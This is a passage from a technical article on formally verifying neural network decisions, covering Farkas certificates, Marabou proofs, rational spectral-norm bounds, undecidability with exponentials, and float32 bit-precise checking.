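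All the coefficients are rational. The simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programming, uses only the four basic operations and comparisons, so a program can run it without rounding. It then needs no feasibility tolerance, and its answer for each pattern is correct. But the method rewrites the equations many times, and the divisions produce long fractions. Some general-purpose logic programs, called SMT solvers, handle linear constraints with sound arithmetic. Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022) report in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* that earlier work found these solvers highly ineffective at verifying whole networks.

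A faster approach is to let a floating-point solver search and to check only its answer exactly. If the solver finds a counterexample, the checker evaluates the network on it. If the solver reports that no solution exists, it can supply a Farkas certificate, a list of multipliers that turns the constraints into an obvious contradiction. For inequalities written as Av ≤ b, where v is the vector of variables, the certificate is a vector y with

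y ≥ 0, yᵀA = 0 and yᵀb < 0.

Take a network with the margin 2 − 3·ReLU(x), and the claim that this margin is positive for every x between −1/2 and 1/2. If the ReLU is active, a violation means 2 − 3x ≤ 0. This condition and the upper limit of the region give two inequalities:

2x ≤ 1
−3x ≤ −2

The certificate is (3, 2). Multiplying the inequalities by these numbers gives 6x ≤ 3 and −6x ≤ −4, and adding them gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. The checker only has to confirm that both multipliers are nonnegative, that 3·2 + 2·(−3) is zero, and that 3·1 + 2·(−2) is negative. If the ReLU is inactive, a violation means 2 ≤ 0, which is already false, so the claim holds in both cases.

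Farkas' lemma guarantees that a certificate exists whenever a list of linear inequalities has no solution. If the coefficients are rational, the multipliers can be rational too. Gokavarapu also proves that a certificate for d variables needs at most d + 1 nonzero multipliers, however many inequalities there are. The example has one variable and uses two nonzero multipliers.

Similar certificates prove individual bounds. In one of his examples, a ReLU has the input s = −2x − 1/5, with x ≥ 0. Adding twice the inequality −x ≤ 0 to s + 2x ≤ −1/5 gives s ≤ −1/5. The ReLU is therefore always inactive, so the verifier does not have to split on it.

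If a tie passes the check, a violation is a strictly negative margin, which the non-strict inequalities in Av ≤ b cannot express. In another of Gokavarapu's examples, the Farkas certificate therefore excludes only margins of −1/12 or less. To prove that the margin m is never negative, he derives m ≥ 0 directly, using the same kind of certificate that proved s ≤ −1/5.

Rounded multipliers can fail an exact check even when the solver is right. In the two-inequality example, a solver might return 1 and 0.667 instead of 1 and 2/3. The x terms then add up to −0.001x instead of cancelling, so the checker rejects the certificate. Increasing the first multiplier to 1.0005 repairs the certificate, because the x terms then cancel exactly and the right-hand side is 1.0005 − 1.334 = −0.3335.

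### Proofs from Marabou

Marabou is a verifier that runs the simplex method in floating point and splits on ReLUs. Isac and colleagues extended it to produce certificates that tolerate small errors in their multipliers. Marabou writes the network as equations with zero on the right-hand side and gives every variable a lower and an upper bound. The certificate has a multiplier of either sign for each equation. The checker multiplies the equations by these numbers, adds them, and uses the bounds to find the largest value the resulting left-hand side can take. If this value is negative, the left-hand side can never equal zero, so the equations have no solution within the bounds.

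In their example, the combined equation is −2x₁ + 2x₂ − b = 0, where x₁ is at least 2, x₂ is at most 1 and b is at least 0. The left-hand side is at most −4 + 2 − 0 = −2, so it cannot equal 0. Slightly different multipliers would give an upper bound near −2, which would still prove the contradiction.

Marabou can produce these multipliers with little extra work. The simplex method only adds multiples of equations to one another, so the extended program records the multiples. Because it tightens the variables' bounds thousands of times during a run, it keeps one vector of multipliers for each current bound and updates it, instead of storing a proof for each change. Some bounds follow from a property of the ReLU instead of from the equations. For example, a ReLU's input can never exceed its output, so an upper bound on the output also applies to the input. The program records such steps separately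 in the proof, and the checker accepts them only if they match a fixed list of rules.

The complete proof is a tree. Each branching point splits on one ReLU, and each leaf contains a certificate that one combination of cases leads to a contradiction. The checker confirms that every split covers both states of the ReLU, updates the bounds, and tests the certificate at each leaf.

Isac and colleagues tested this on 180 questions about ACAS-Xu networks. Marabou reported that 113 had no counterexample, and the proofs for these contained more than 1.46 million leaves. The check failed at only 77 leaves, in 16 questions. Isac and colleagues passed those leaves to cvc5, an SMT solver, which confirmed in under 20 seconds each that none had a solution. Marabou's conclusions at those leaves were therefore right, although its certificates were wrong. Producing the proofs added 5.7% to the running time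 on average, and checking them usually took less time than the original search.

These results do not provide an exact proof for all 113 questions. The checker was a C++ program that used floating-point arithmetic, although it avoided division to limit errors. The proofs also began after Marabou's preprocessing step, so checking them could not reveal a mistake in that step.

Desmartin, Isac and colleagues (2024), in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification*, replaced the C++ program with one that uses arbitrary-precision arithmetic. They wrote it in Imandra, a system for running programs and proving theorems about them. Imandra checked their proof that a valid certificate rules out every solution, including when some inequalities are strict. They also proved some properties of the code that handles the tree, but left a proof of the complete checker to future work. The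 new checker is more reliable than the C++ version but does not scale as well.

An exact checker would have rejected the false certificates that Zombori and colleagues obtained from MIPVerify, because their network had counterexamples in real arithmetic and no valid Farkas certificate exists for constraints that have a solution. The checker would still accept a certificate that is correct in real arithmetic but false for the deployed network because of rounding.

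Long proofs are a further limitation. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the size of Marabou's proofs depends heavily on the number of splits, which can be exponential in the number of neurons. A general way to keep the proofs to polynomial size would settle a major open problem in complexity theory by showing that NP equals coNP.

### Spectral norms in rational arithmetic

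A certifier that uses a Lipschitz constant L does not need activation patterns. It compares the margin with L·ε, so its guarantee holds only if L is large enough. For the margin between two classes, L is the product of the hidden layers' spectral norms and the length of the difference between the two classes' weight rows. Tobler and colleagues compute an upper bound on L in rational arithmetic. They wrote their certifier in Dafny, a programming language that has a built-in program verifier and stores real numbers as fractions of any length.

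A spectral norm is usually irrational, so exact rational arithmetic can only enclose or approximate it. The usual approximation, the power method, repeatedly multiplies a vector by MᵀM, where M is the weight matrix, and measures how much M stretches the result. M stretches no vector by more than its spectral norm, so the estimate approaches the norm from below. *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), a review of networks designed for certification, warns that stopping early gives too small a value of L and therefore too large a certified radius.

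Gram iteration approaches the spectral norm of a matrix M from above. It starts with A₀ = M and computes A₁ = A₀ᵀA₀, A₂ = A₁ᵀA₁ and so on, squaring the spectral norm at each step. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of the squared entries, is never smaller than the spectral norm, so taking the square root of A_n's Frobenius norm n times gives an upper bound on the spectral norm of M.

The table compares the two methods on a diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, whose spectral norm is 2. The power method starts from the vector (1, 1).

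| Steps | Power method | Gram iteration |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.581 | 2.236 |
| 1 | 1.955 | 2.031 |
| 2 | 1.997 | 2.001 |

Exact arithmetic does not protect against mistakes in the algorithm. Leino and colleagues' program estimated norms with the power method and added 10^-9 to a vector's length before dividing by it, to avoid division by zero. With small weights, this made the estimated norm far too small. Tobler and colleagues exploited the error by repeatedly halving the weights in one layer of an MNIST network and doubling those in the next, which barely changes the network's function. At a radius of 1.58, the program reported that 98.42% of test images were both correctly classified and robust. They found counterexamples for 8,682 of the 10,000 images. The machine-checked proof of their own certifier rules out such errors. The proof takes a few standard facts about matrices as axioms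 and covers only ReLU networks without biases.

Gram iteration also produces very long numbers. Each step multiplies matrix entries together, which roughly doubles their number of digits, so after 12 steps they would be about 4,000 times as long. Tobler and colleagues therefore divide each new matrix by a bound on its Frobenius norm and truncate its entries to 16 decimal places. They bound the truncation error and add this bound back when they take the square roots.

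A rounded square root could be too small, so the certifier uses Heron's method, which replaces an estimate r of √x with (r + x/r)/2. Starting from 2, the estimates for √2 are 3/2, 17/12 and so on, all fractions slightly above the true value. The certifier stops when an estimate changes by no more than 10^-11. This stopping rule is why it gave a bound of 7.3·10^-12 for the network with two tiny weights, whose true constant is about 2.4·10^-38. The estimates started at 1 and roughly halved each time, and it stopped at 2^-37.

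The verified certifier accepted nearly as many test images as the unverified program, with 0.02 percentage points fewer on MNIST and 0.30 points fewer on CIFAR-10. Certifying one output takes about 8 milliseconds, but computing the Lipschitz bounds beforehand took 17 minutes for MNIST and 19 hours for CIFAR-10. Murray attributes the CIFAR-10 time to the input layer, which has 3,072 inputs. Multiplying two square matrices of that size takes about 60 times as many multiplications as for MNIST's 784 inputs.

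A direct bound would be much faster, but too loose. Murray found that the Frobenius norm of the original matrix overestimates each hidden layer's spectral norm by a factor of 4 to 16. The product over all the layers is then 10^4 to 10^10 times too large, so no input would pass.

He instead runs Gram iteration in float64 and keeps track of the rounding error. If A has p rows, the computed product differs from AᵀA by at most

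γ_p · ‖A‖_F²,

measured in the Frobenius norm and leaving out a tiny underflow term. Here ‖A‖_F is the Frobenius norm of A, and γ_p is the factor from the error bound for a weighted sum. For 3,072 terms in float64, γ_p is only about 3.4·10^-13. At each step, the program adds this bound to the error from rounding the rescaled matrix back to float64. It carries the total through the square roots, which it rounds up. Murray proved in Rocq that the result is never below the true norm, provided that the program's checks for problems such as overflow pass.

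The program still tracks the errors with fractions, but the number of fraction operations grows only with the square of the layer's width, while the number of float64 multiplications grows with the cube. Because M and its transpose have the same spectral norm, Murray can also start from the 512-by-512 matrix MMᵀ for CIFAR-10's 512-neuron input layer, instead of the 3,072-by-3,072 matrix MᵀM. The calculation for the whole CIFAR-10 network took 19.5 seconds on a newer laptop. For each layer of the three image networks, the relative difference between this bound and the one from rational arithmetic was at most 3.5·10^-11.

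## Where exact arithmetic cannot be applied

Exact rational arithmetic works for ReLU networks because their operations turn rational numbers into rational numbers. Many networks also contain operations that can produce irrational numbers, such as the square roots in normalization layers and the exponentials in sigmoid, tanh and softmax. A program can still compute exactly with square roots, but the running time can grow very quickly. Exponentials mostly give numbers that no combination of fractions and roots can represent, so a program has to compute bounds on them, and bounds alone usually cannot prove a tie with the threshold.

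### Square roots in normalization layers

Layer normalization, which is common in language models, subtracts the mean of a layer's values from each value and divides the results by √(v + c), where v is the variance of the values and c is a small constant. If the values are rational, so is v + c, but its square root usually is not. Batch normalization is easier to handle because after training it divides by a constant. A program can round the factor once and store it as a weight. The resulting network is slightly different but has only rational weights.

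The square root of a rational number is algebraic, meaning it is a solution of a polynomial equation with whole-number coefficients. Sums, products and quotients of algebraic numbers are algebraic too, and programs can compare them exactly. If a ReLU network has a single normalization, just before its last weighted sum, the margin has the form p + q√r with rational p, q and r, and a program can find its sign by comparing the squares of the two terms. For example, 17 − 12√2 is positive because 17² is 289 and 12² · 2 is 288.

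Each further normalization adds a root, often of an expression that already contains roots, and can double the degree of the polynomial that defines the margin, so with k roots the degree can reach 2^k. *Calcium* (Johansson, 2020) presents a library for exact computation and times it on a small case, x = √2 + √3 + √5 + √7 + √11 + √13 + √17, which has degree 128. The algebra system SageMath, which combines the roots into a single number system, took 2,200 seconds to confirm that x − (x − 1) − 1 is zero. Calcium, which keeps the roots as separate symbols that cancel, took 0.003 seconds.

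Most calculations simplify less easily. In another test, Calcium applied a discrete Fourier transform, which forms N weighted sums of N inputs. It then applied the inverse transform and proved that the result equalled the input. With square roots as inputs, this took 0.17 seconds for N = 20 and 38 seconds for N = 100. The number of multiplications grew 25-fold, while the time grew more than 200-fold. Layers in language models often have thousands of inputs.

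Ties also become harder to prove with intervals. For a ReLU network, the separation bound requires a number of digits proportional to the depth, but each square root can double that number. To bound the distance between x and 19, for example, one can change the signs of the seven square roots in x in all 128 possible ways and multiply the resulting values of x − 19. The product is a nonzero whole number, so its absolute value is at least 1. The other 127 factors each have absolute value at most 38.1, so x differs from 19 by at least 38.1^-127, or about 10^-201. The actual difference is 0.07, but a general method can rely only on the bound.

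### Exponentials

In 1882, Lindemann proved that e^a is transcendental (not algebraic) for every nonzero algebraic number a. The sigmoid of a nonzero rational number a is also transcendental. If 1/(1 + e^−a) were algebraic, solving for e^−a would give an algebraic number, which contradicts Lindemann's theorem. The same argument works for tanh.

A program can store e^0.3 as a symbol and manipulate it without error. But to find the sign of a sum of such symbols, it needs numerical bounds, which it can compute with the enclosure rules for exponentials, sigmoid and tanh.

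### Thresholds on softmax probabilities

Some decisions do not need the exponentials at all. Softmax turns scores s₁, …, s_k into probabilities by dividing each e^(sᵢ) by the sum of all of them. With two classes, the first probability is

p₁ = 1 / (1 + e^−(s₁ − s₂)).

The probability p₁ increases with s₁ − s₂ and equals 0.5 when the scores are equal, so p₁ > 0.5 exactly when s₁ > s₂. Exact arithmetic can check whether s₁ > s₂ if the rest of the network uses only ReLUs and weighted sums.

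For a threshold of 0.9, the condition becomes e^(s₁ − s₂) > 9, or

s₁ − s₂ > ln 9 ≈ 2.19722.

The decision now depends on comparing the score difference d with the constant ln 9, so the program doesn't need to compute an exponential of the scores. If the scores are rational, d is also rational and cannot equal ln 9, because Lindemann's theorem rules out e^d = 9 for rational d. A program can therefore compute d exactly and enclose ln 9 in narrower and narrower intervals until d lies outside. For any other rational threshold t between 0 and 1, the constant is ln(t/(1 − t)), which d can equal only when t = 0.5.

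If the program stores the threshold 0.9 in float32, rounding makes the corresponding constant about 2.6 · 10^-7 smaller than ln 9. A score difference that falls between these two values passes one test but fails the other.

With more classes, the highest score still has the highest probability, but a fixed threshold no longer depends on a single difference. For three classes, "p₁ > 0.5" means

e^(s₂ − s₁) + e^(s₃ − s₁) < 1.

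The Lindemann-Weierstrass theorem rules out most ties here. Chow's *What is a closed-form number?* states that if algebraic numbers are linearly independent over the rationals, their exponentials satisfy no nontrivial polynomial equation with rational coefficients. An equivalent form is easier to apply. If a₁, …, aₙ are different algebraic numbers and c₁, …, cₙ are algebraic coefficients, then c₁e^(a₁) + … + cₙe^(aₙ) is zero only when every coefficient is zero.

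At a threshold t, a tie between p₁ and t means that

(1 − t)·e^(s₁) − t·(e^(s₂) + … + e^(s_k)) = 0.

If the scores are rational, a tie requires all k scores to be equal, and then t must be 1/k. A rival score that differed from s₁ would leave a term with a negative coefficient that no other term can cancel.

These results concern the network in real arithmetic. A deployed network that computes the probabilities can still produce a false tie. For example, if it applies a sigmoid to the scores 20 and 21, both results are so close to 1 that even a correctly rounded float32 function returns exactly 1 for each. Comparing the scores directly avoids this tie, so removing the final exponential improves the deployed network and makes it easier to check.

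The program can avoid exponentials only in the last step. Hidden layers with sigmoids feed their values into further sums, and transformers, the networks behind most language models, use softmax in every attention layer to weight their inputs. In both cases, the program has to compute with the exponentials.

### Raising the precision until the sign is clear

For a point decision, a program can compute bounds on the margin and repeat the calculation more precisely whenever the bounds include zero:

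1. Choose a starting precision, such as 64 bits.
2. Compute an enclosure [L, U] of the margin, with outward rounding.
3. Answer yes if L > 0 and no if U < 0.
4. Otherwise double the precision and return to step 2.

If three classes have scores 1, 0.307 and 0.3067, the first has a probability above 0.5 exactly when the margin 1 − e^−0.693 − e^−0.6933 is positive. With four decimal places, the two exponentials lie in [0.5000, 0.5001] and [0.4999, 0.5000], so the margin lies in [−0.0001, 0.0001] and its sign is undetermined. With eight places, the margin lies in [0.00000280, 0.00000282], so the probability exceeds 0.5. The Lindemann-Weierstrass theorem guarantees in advance that some finite precision is enough to determine the sign, but it does not specify how many places are needed.

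Several libraries provide arithmetic of any chosen precision. MPFR computes floating-point numbers with correct rounding, and MPFI uses it to provide interval arithmetic. *Arb* (Johansson, 2016) describes a library that stores an interval as a midpoint and a radius, for example 3.14159265 ± 4·10^-9. Only the midpoint needs all the digits, so computing at high precision takes about half as much work as it would with two endpoints. Arb's routines for exponentials and many other functions return intervals that contain the true value.

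One of Johansson's examples computes sin(π + e^−10000), a tiny negative number, starting at 64 bits of precision and doubling the precision after each failed attempt. The first eight enclosures all contain zero. The ninth, at 16,384 bits, gives about −1.135 · 10^-4343. If doubling the precision at least doubles the running time, the eight failed attempts together take less time than the ninth. *Nemo/Hecke* (2017), which describes software that includes Arb, recommends the same strategy for many other problems.

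The loop ends if and only if there is no tie, provided that the width of the enclosures shrinks to zero as the precision grows. Every enclosure [L, U] contains the true margin m. If m is not zero, an enclosure narrower than |m| cannot also contain zero, so the loop eventually stops with the right answer. If m is zero, L is never positive and U is never negative, so the loop runs forever. A program can add a rule that recognises the interval [0, 0] as a tie, but enclosures that involve rounded exponentials normally have some width.

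For a single, exactly known input, the width of the computed interval shrinks to zero as precision increases if all the network's operations are continuous and no denominator is zero. For a whole region of inputs, the program also has to split the region, because interval arithmetic loses track of how quantities depend on each other, which keeps the interval wide at any precision.

A nonzero margin can still need an impractical number of bits. Johansson notes that tanh(10000) agrees with 1 to 28,852 bits, so a program needs at least that precision to show that it is below 1. Nested exponentials can need far more. The number exp(−e^(−e^N)) is always less than 1, but proving it numerically takes about 32,000 bits for N = 10 and 700 million for N = 20. Trained networks rarely have arguments this large, but the definition of a network allows them.

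Johansson warns that interval arithmetic does not protect against bugs in the libraries that implement it. When he compared Arb with MPFR on random inputs, he found that MPFR 3.1.3 sometimes returned wrong square roots and wrong values of two special functions. MPFR's developers quickly fixed the errors, but the library was already widely used, and the errors occurred on ordinary inputs.

### Filters

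Most margins are far enough from zero for ordinary arithmetic, so running every decision at high precision would waste time. Computational geometry has the same problem. Its programs constantly ask which side of a line a point is on, and the answer is the sign of a short expression,

(a_x − c_x)(b_y − c_y) − (a_y − c_y)(b_x − c_x),

where a, b and c are points in the plane. For such tests, Fortune and Van Wyk proposed a floating-point filter. It checks an ordinary floating-point result against an error bound, like the comparison of m̂ with E for networks, and computes exactly only if the sign is still in doubt.

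In *Robust Adaptive Floating-Point Geometric Predicates* (1996), Shewchuk replaced the single step to exact arithmetic with four stages. The first does the ordinary calculation with an error bound. The second multiplies the rounded coordinate differences exactly, the third adds an approximate correction for the rounding in those differences, and the fourth computes the result exactly. His program stops as soon as the sign of the result is certain.

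Shewchuk's exact arithmetic works because, as long as nothing overflows, the rounding error of a floating-point addition is itself a floating-point number, and a few more operations recover it. For 2^24 + 1 in float32, his method keeps both the rounded sum, 2^24, and the error, 1, so subtracting 2^24 later gives the correct result, 1.

On a workstation of the time, the plain calculation took 0.15 microseconds, the first stage with its error check took between 0.22 and 0.28, and a decision that needed the exact stage took 8.35. Shewchuk also tested the method inside a program that connects a million points into triangles. For random points, the first stage settled all 9.5 million tests. For points on a tilted grid, where many lie almost on a line, it could not settle about 1.3% of the tests, and only three reached the exact stage. The complete program took 8% longer than a version without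 the error checks on random points and 29% longer on the grid.

Rounding errors can prevent the unprotected version from finishing, as well as make its output slightly wrong. On a three-dimensional grid, they produced contradictory answers about where points lay, which sent the program into an infinite loop.

Shewchuk found that expressions still undecided after the third stage were nearly always exactly zero. The slowest stage therefore mostly confirms ties. Networks with exponentials lack this stage because exact arithmetic cannot be applied to them.

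A filter for such a network could start with a float32 run and an error bound, then use float64, and then multiple-precision intervals. Each stage would probably have to redo the whole computation. Shewchuk's stages reuse earlier results by expanding the expression into many terms, but he reports that this already scales poorly for determinants much larger than 5 by 5.

### Why no program can recognise every tie

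One might hope for a better algorithm that detects ties whenever refinement fails to end. For real numbers in general, no such algorithm exists.

A real number is computable if some program, given any n, returns a fraction within 2^-n of the number. Every output of a network with rational weights, rational inputs and the usual activation functions is computable, but so are much stranger numbers. Gao, Avigad and Clarke (2012), in *Delta-Decidability over the Reals*, use one of these to prove that no algorithm can decide whether two computable numbers are equal. A simplified version of their proof follows.

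No algorithm can decide, for every computable number, whether it equals zero. For any computer program P, let a be 2^-t if P stops after t steps, and 0 if P never stops. This number is computable, because running P for n steps is enough to approximate it within 2^-n. If P has stopped by then, a is known exactly; if not, a is smaller than 2^-n, so 0 is a close enough approximation. An algorithm that could decide whether a equals zero would also decide whether P ever stops, and Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program.

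One direction remains possible, because refinement eventually proves that two different numbers are different. Only equality can stay open forever.

The proof leaves open whether an algorithm can decide ties in neural networks. It uses numbers that encode arbitrary programs, whereas a network combines rational numbers with a few known functions. Such an algorithm does exist for some networks.

### Ties with one layer of exponentials and with several

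A network with one hidden layer of sigmoids has a margin of the form

b + c₁·σ(a₁) + … + cₙ·σ(aₙ),

where σ is the sigmoid. For a rational input and rational weights, all the numbers aᵢ, b and cᵢ are rational. Lindemann's theorem then leads to a simple test for ties. Replace σ(0) with 1/2 and σ(−a) with 1 − σ(a), so that only positive arguments remain, and combine the terms that have the same argument. The margin is zero exactly if everything cancels.

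The test works because all the arguments are whole multiples of 1/q for some whole number q. With y = e^(−1/q), each remaining sigmoid is 1/(1 + y^p) for a positive whole number p. Since y is transcendental, the margin can be zero only if the formula is zero for every value of y at which it is defined. Functions 1/(1 + y^p) with different values of p cannot cancel one another or a constant, so all the coefficients must be zero.

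For example, σ(1) + σ(−1) − 1 is a tie, but intervals of any precision can only show that it is very close to zero. The test replaces σ(−1) with 1 − σ(1), which reduces the expression to zero. If a program runs this test first, any refinement it then starts is certain to finish. The identity tanh(x) = 2σ(2x) − 1 extends the test to tanh.

A second hidden layer takes exponentials of numbers that are usually transcendental, but the Lindemann-Weierstrass theorem covers only algebraic exponents. Very little is known about transcendental exponents. Chow points out that nobody has even proved that e + π is transcendental.

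Schanuel's conjecture would fill most of this gap. It states that if the complex numbers z₁, …, zₙ are linearly independent over the rationals, then at least n of the 2n numbers

z₁, …, zₙ, e^(z₁), …, e^(zₙ)

are algebraically independent, which means that no polynomial equation with rational coefficients connects them. For z₁ = 1 and z₂ = e, the four numbers are 1, e, e and e^e. At least two must be independent, and these can only be e and e^e. The conjecture therefore implies that e^e, about 15.154, does not equal any rational threshold. Without the conjecture, nobody has ruled this out.

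Richardson devised a procedure to test whether a number built from exponentials, logarithms and algebraic operations is zero. If it stops, its answer is correct, and he proved that it always stops if Schanuel's conjecture is true. According to Johansson, it would run forever only on a counterexample to the conjecture. Chow considers the problem more or less solved in practice, but Johansson reports that apparently nobody has implemented the full procedure.

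The Calcium library tests whether a number is zero by alternating between computing an enclosure and searching for an algebraic relation that would make the number zero. If the enclosure excludes zero, Calcium returns "false". If it finds a relation and proves it, it returns "true". Otherwise it doubles the precision and tries again, typically from 64 up to 4,096 bits, and returns "unknown" if it still has no answer. Johansson recommends Calcium as a second step, when direct numerical evaluation has run into an exact comparison. Its largest tests took minutes for a transform of 100 numbers, so it is more likely to help with a small final layer than with a whole network.

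Schanuel's conjecture concerns only the exponential function, so it does not cover the exact form of the GELU activation function, which uses the error function.

### Regions and Tarski's exponential function problem

For a region decision, a smallest margin of exactly zero corresponds to a tie. The claim to be checked is that the margin is positive everywhere in a closed, bounded region. If the smallest margin is positive, splitting the region finely enough and raising the precision eventually proves the claim. If the margin is negative somewhere, it is also negative at nearby rational points, and a systematic search eventually finds one. Both procedures can run forever only when the smallest margin is zero.

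It is not known whether any algorithm could settle every case. *DNN Verification, Reachability, and the Exponential Function Problem* (Isac, Zohar and colleagues, 2023) connects this question to a problem that Tarski posed in the 1950s. Tarski had found an algorithm that decides every statement about the real numbers built from addition, multiplication, comparisons, logical connectives and the quantifiers "for all" and "there exists". He asked whether there is also an algorithm for statements that can include the exponential function.

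Isac and colleagues consider networks with rational weights that use ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and NLReLU, a less common activation function defined as ln(max(0, x) + 1). Verifying such a network means deciding whether some input and its output together satisfy a given property. They prove that an algorithm can decide this in every case if and only if Tarski's problem has a positive answer.

One half of the proof translates networks into Tarski's language. The equation y = σ(x) becomes (e^x + 1)·y = e^x, and similar equations describe tanh and NLReLU. An algorithm for Tarski's problem would therefore verify these networks.

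The other half uses the networks to express exponentials and products. For x between 0 and 1, the inverse functions of sigmoid and tanh satisfy

σ⁻¹(x) − 2·tanh⁻¹(x) + ln(1 + x) = ln x.

NLReLU contains the term ln(1 + x), so the activation functions together can define the logarithm. A network multiplies only by fixed weights, so products of variables must be expressed as sums of logarithms, using ln(ab) = ln a + ln b. Verification questions can then express enough of Tarski's problem that answering them would settle all of it.

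The proof that a verification algorithm would solve Tarski's problem depends on NLReLU. For networks that use only ReLU, sigmoid and tanh, Isac and colleagues could prove only the other direction, that a solution to Tarski's problem would give a verification algorithm. Verifying such networks might therefore be easier. Isac and colleagues also cite an earlier result that verification is decidable for sigmoid networks with a single hidden layer.

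The theorem does not rule out verification. Macintyre and Wilkie proved that Tarski's problem has a positive answer if Schanuel's conjecture is true, so the conjecture would also make verification decidable for all these networks. But the existence of an algorithm does not mean that it is fast. Verification of ReLU networks is decidable without any conjecture, but it is NP-complete.

### Allowing a tolerance

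Gao and colleagues avoid the difficulty by changing the question. The user chooses a tolerance δ > 0, and for the claim that the margin is positive throughout a region, the algorithm returns one of two answers:

- "true": the margin is positive everywhere in the region.
- "δ-false": the stricter claim, that the margin exceeds δ everywhere in the region, is false.

If the smallest margin is positive but no greater than δ, both answers are correct and the algorithm may return either. This makes the problem solvable, because the algorithm no longer has to distinguish zero from numbers just above it.

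In outline, the algorithm approximates the smallest margin once, with an error below δ/4, and compares the result with δ/2. If the approximation is at least δ/2, the smallest margin is greater than δ/4, so the claim is true. If the approximation is less than δ/2, the smallest margin is less than 3δ/4, so the stricter claim is false and the algorithm returns "δ-false". With δ = 0.01, the error must be below 0.0025 and the cutoff is 0.005, so an approximation of 0.006 proves the original claim, while 0.004 gives "δ-false". If the smallest margin is exactly zero, the algorithm still finishes and returns "δ-false".

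The method works for any computable functions, including exponentials, and for any statement in which every variable has a bounded range. Finding the smallest margin can still take a very long time. Gao and colleagues prove that, with functions such as exp and sine, deciding whether a suitable input exists in a bounded region is NP-complete when a tolerance is allowed. In this respect, networks with exponentials are about as hard to check with a tolerance as ReLU networks are without one. Isac and colleagues cite a similar result for networks with sigmoids, where an algorithm only has to find the largest output to within an error of ε.

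The second theorem of Isac and colleagues shows that this covers more than single thresholds. It combines several linear conditions on the outputs into one new output whose sign gives the answer. For example, a ≥ 0 and b ≥ 0 both hold exactly when −ReLU(−a) − ReLU(−b) ≥ 0. However, a tolerance on the new output is not quite the same as a tolerance on each original score, and Isac and colleagues leave the relation between the two for later work.

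An answer of "true" proves the claim for the real-arithmetic network. An answer of "δ-false" is much weaker. It means only that some input has a margin of at most δ, so there may be no violation, and a smaller δ may change the answer to "true". If the user knew that the smallest margin was not between 0 and δ, every answer would settle the original claim, but no algorithm can check this condition in general. Gao and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whenever the original question is.

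A method is *delta-complete* if it always stops with a correct answer of this kind. The solver dReal follows this approach and also produces proofs of its answers that other programs can check, according to *Descriptive Control Theory* (2014).

The tolerance δ does not account for rounding in the deployed network. Given a proven bound E on that network's rounding error throughout the region, including errors in its exponential function, the user can ask whether the margin minus E is always positive. If the answer is "true", the margin is also positive in the deployed network. Choosing δ larger than E without changing the claim would not help, because "true" guarantees only that the margin is positive in real arithmetic.

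### Counting undecided cases as failures

A simpler rule is to refine the enclosure up to a fixed limit of precision or time and count anything still undecided as a failed check. For example, a system that approves a payment only when the margin is positive would reject or refer the payment if the final enclosure included zero. Every approval is then correct for the real-arithmetic network, and the program always stops.

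The final enclosure also bounds the margin. If it is [−10^-300, 10^-300], the margin is at most 10^-300 in absolute value. This rule fixes the amount of computation and reports the accuracy reached, whereas a delta-decision computes as precisely as needed to meet a tolerance chosen in advance. For a region, the final bounds may be wide because the program ran out of time to split it, in which case a failure gives little information about the true margin.

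The table compares the guarantees for testing whether a margin m is positive. For a region decision, m is the smallest margin in the region.

| Method | "Yes" proves | The other answer proves | At a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refinement without a limit | m > 0 | m < 0 | never stops |
| Refinement with a limit, undecided counts as "no" | m > 0 | m is negative or the final bounds include zero | "no" |
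| Delta-decision | m > 0 | m < δ | "δ-false" |
| Richardson's zero test, then refinement (point decisions only) | m > 0 | m ≤ 0 | proves the tie if Schanuel's conjecture is true |

Counting undecided cases as failures requires one outcome to be safe. In a robustness check, withholding the certificate is safe because it makes no false claim. When a network chooses between two classes, often neither outcome is safe. For example, if it must label a picture as a cat or a dog, picking "dog" in every undecided case is a convention, and the program should record it as such instead of reporting a proven decision.

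## Verifying the floating-point program bit by bit

A deployed network approximates e^0.3 by calling a library routine, which carries out a fixed series of additions, multiplications and table look-ups and returns a float32 number. A verifier that checks this program instead of the real-arithmetic network therefore doesn't have to handle transcendental numbers.

Verification first requires a full specification of the program, including its source code, number format and order of operations, which may differ on other hardware. The program's inputs and intermediate results can then take only finitely many values, so it is always possible to decide whether some input in a region violates a threshold, at worst by trying every input. A tie is no harder to check than any other case, because a margin of zero is one of the possible values. To avoid trying every input, bit-precise verifiers turn the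 program into a logical formula and search for a solution.

### Rounding as a logical constraint

The usual encoding represents each float32 variable by 32 unknown bits, and each operation by a formula that connects the bits of its inputs to the bits of its result. This formula includes the rounding. In the neuron that computes 2^24 + 1 − 2^24, for example, the first sum lies between 2^24 and 2^25, where the float32 numbers are the even whole numbers. The rounded value of a sum s in this range is 2k, where k is a whole number with

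|2k − s| ≤ 1, and k is even if |2k − s| = 1.

For s = 2^24 + 1, the first condition allows k = 2^23 and k = 2^23 + 1, and the second leaves only k = 2^23. The sum therefore rounds to 2^24, and the margin is exactly 0. This is the only result the exact constraints allow, and it is the one the deployed network computes. Outward rounding gave an interval from 0 to 2 for this neuron, which was not enough to determine the decision.

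The verifier then adds the limits of the region and the negation of the claim, such as "the margin is at most zero", and passes everything to an SMT solver. Any solution contains an input that violates the claim. If the solver proves that no solution exists, the claim holds for every float32 input in the region. If the encoding and the solver are correct, this method is sound and complete for the deployed network.

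The disadvantage is the size of the formula. Multiplying two 24-bit numbers can involve 576 products of single bits, before any rounding, and a layer with 784 inputs and 256 neurons has about 200,000 multiplications.

### SoftSign in float32

A bit-precise verifier can find the drop in float32 SoftSign, x / (|x| + 1), just above x = 15. To test for it, Manino and colleagues wrote a short C program that takes any two finite float32 numbers x₁ ≤ x₂ and asserts that SoftSign(x₂) ≥ SoftSign(x₁).

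Just below 16, float32 numbers are 2^-20 apart, and just above 16 they are twice as far apart. Adding 1 to float32 numbers slightly above 15 therefore requires rounding for every second one. The table shows the calculation for four neighbouring inputs.

| x | x + 1 after rounding | Float32 SoftSign |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 2^-20 | 16 (rounded down) | 0.93750006 |
| 15 + 2·2^-20 | 16 + 2·2^-20 | 0.9375 |
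| 15 + 3·2^-20 | 16 + 4·2^-20 (rounded up) | 0.93749994 |

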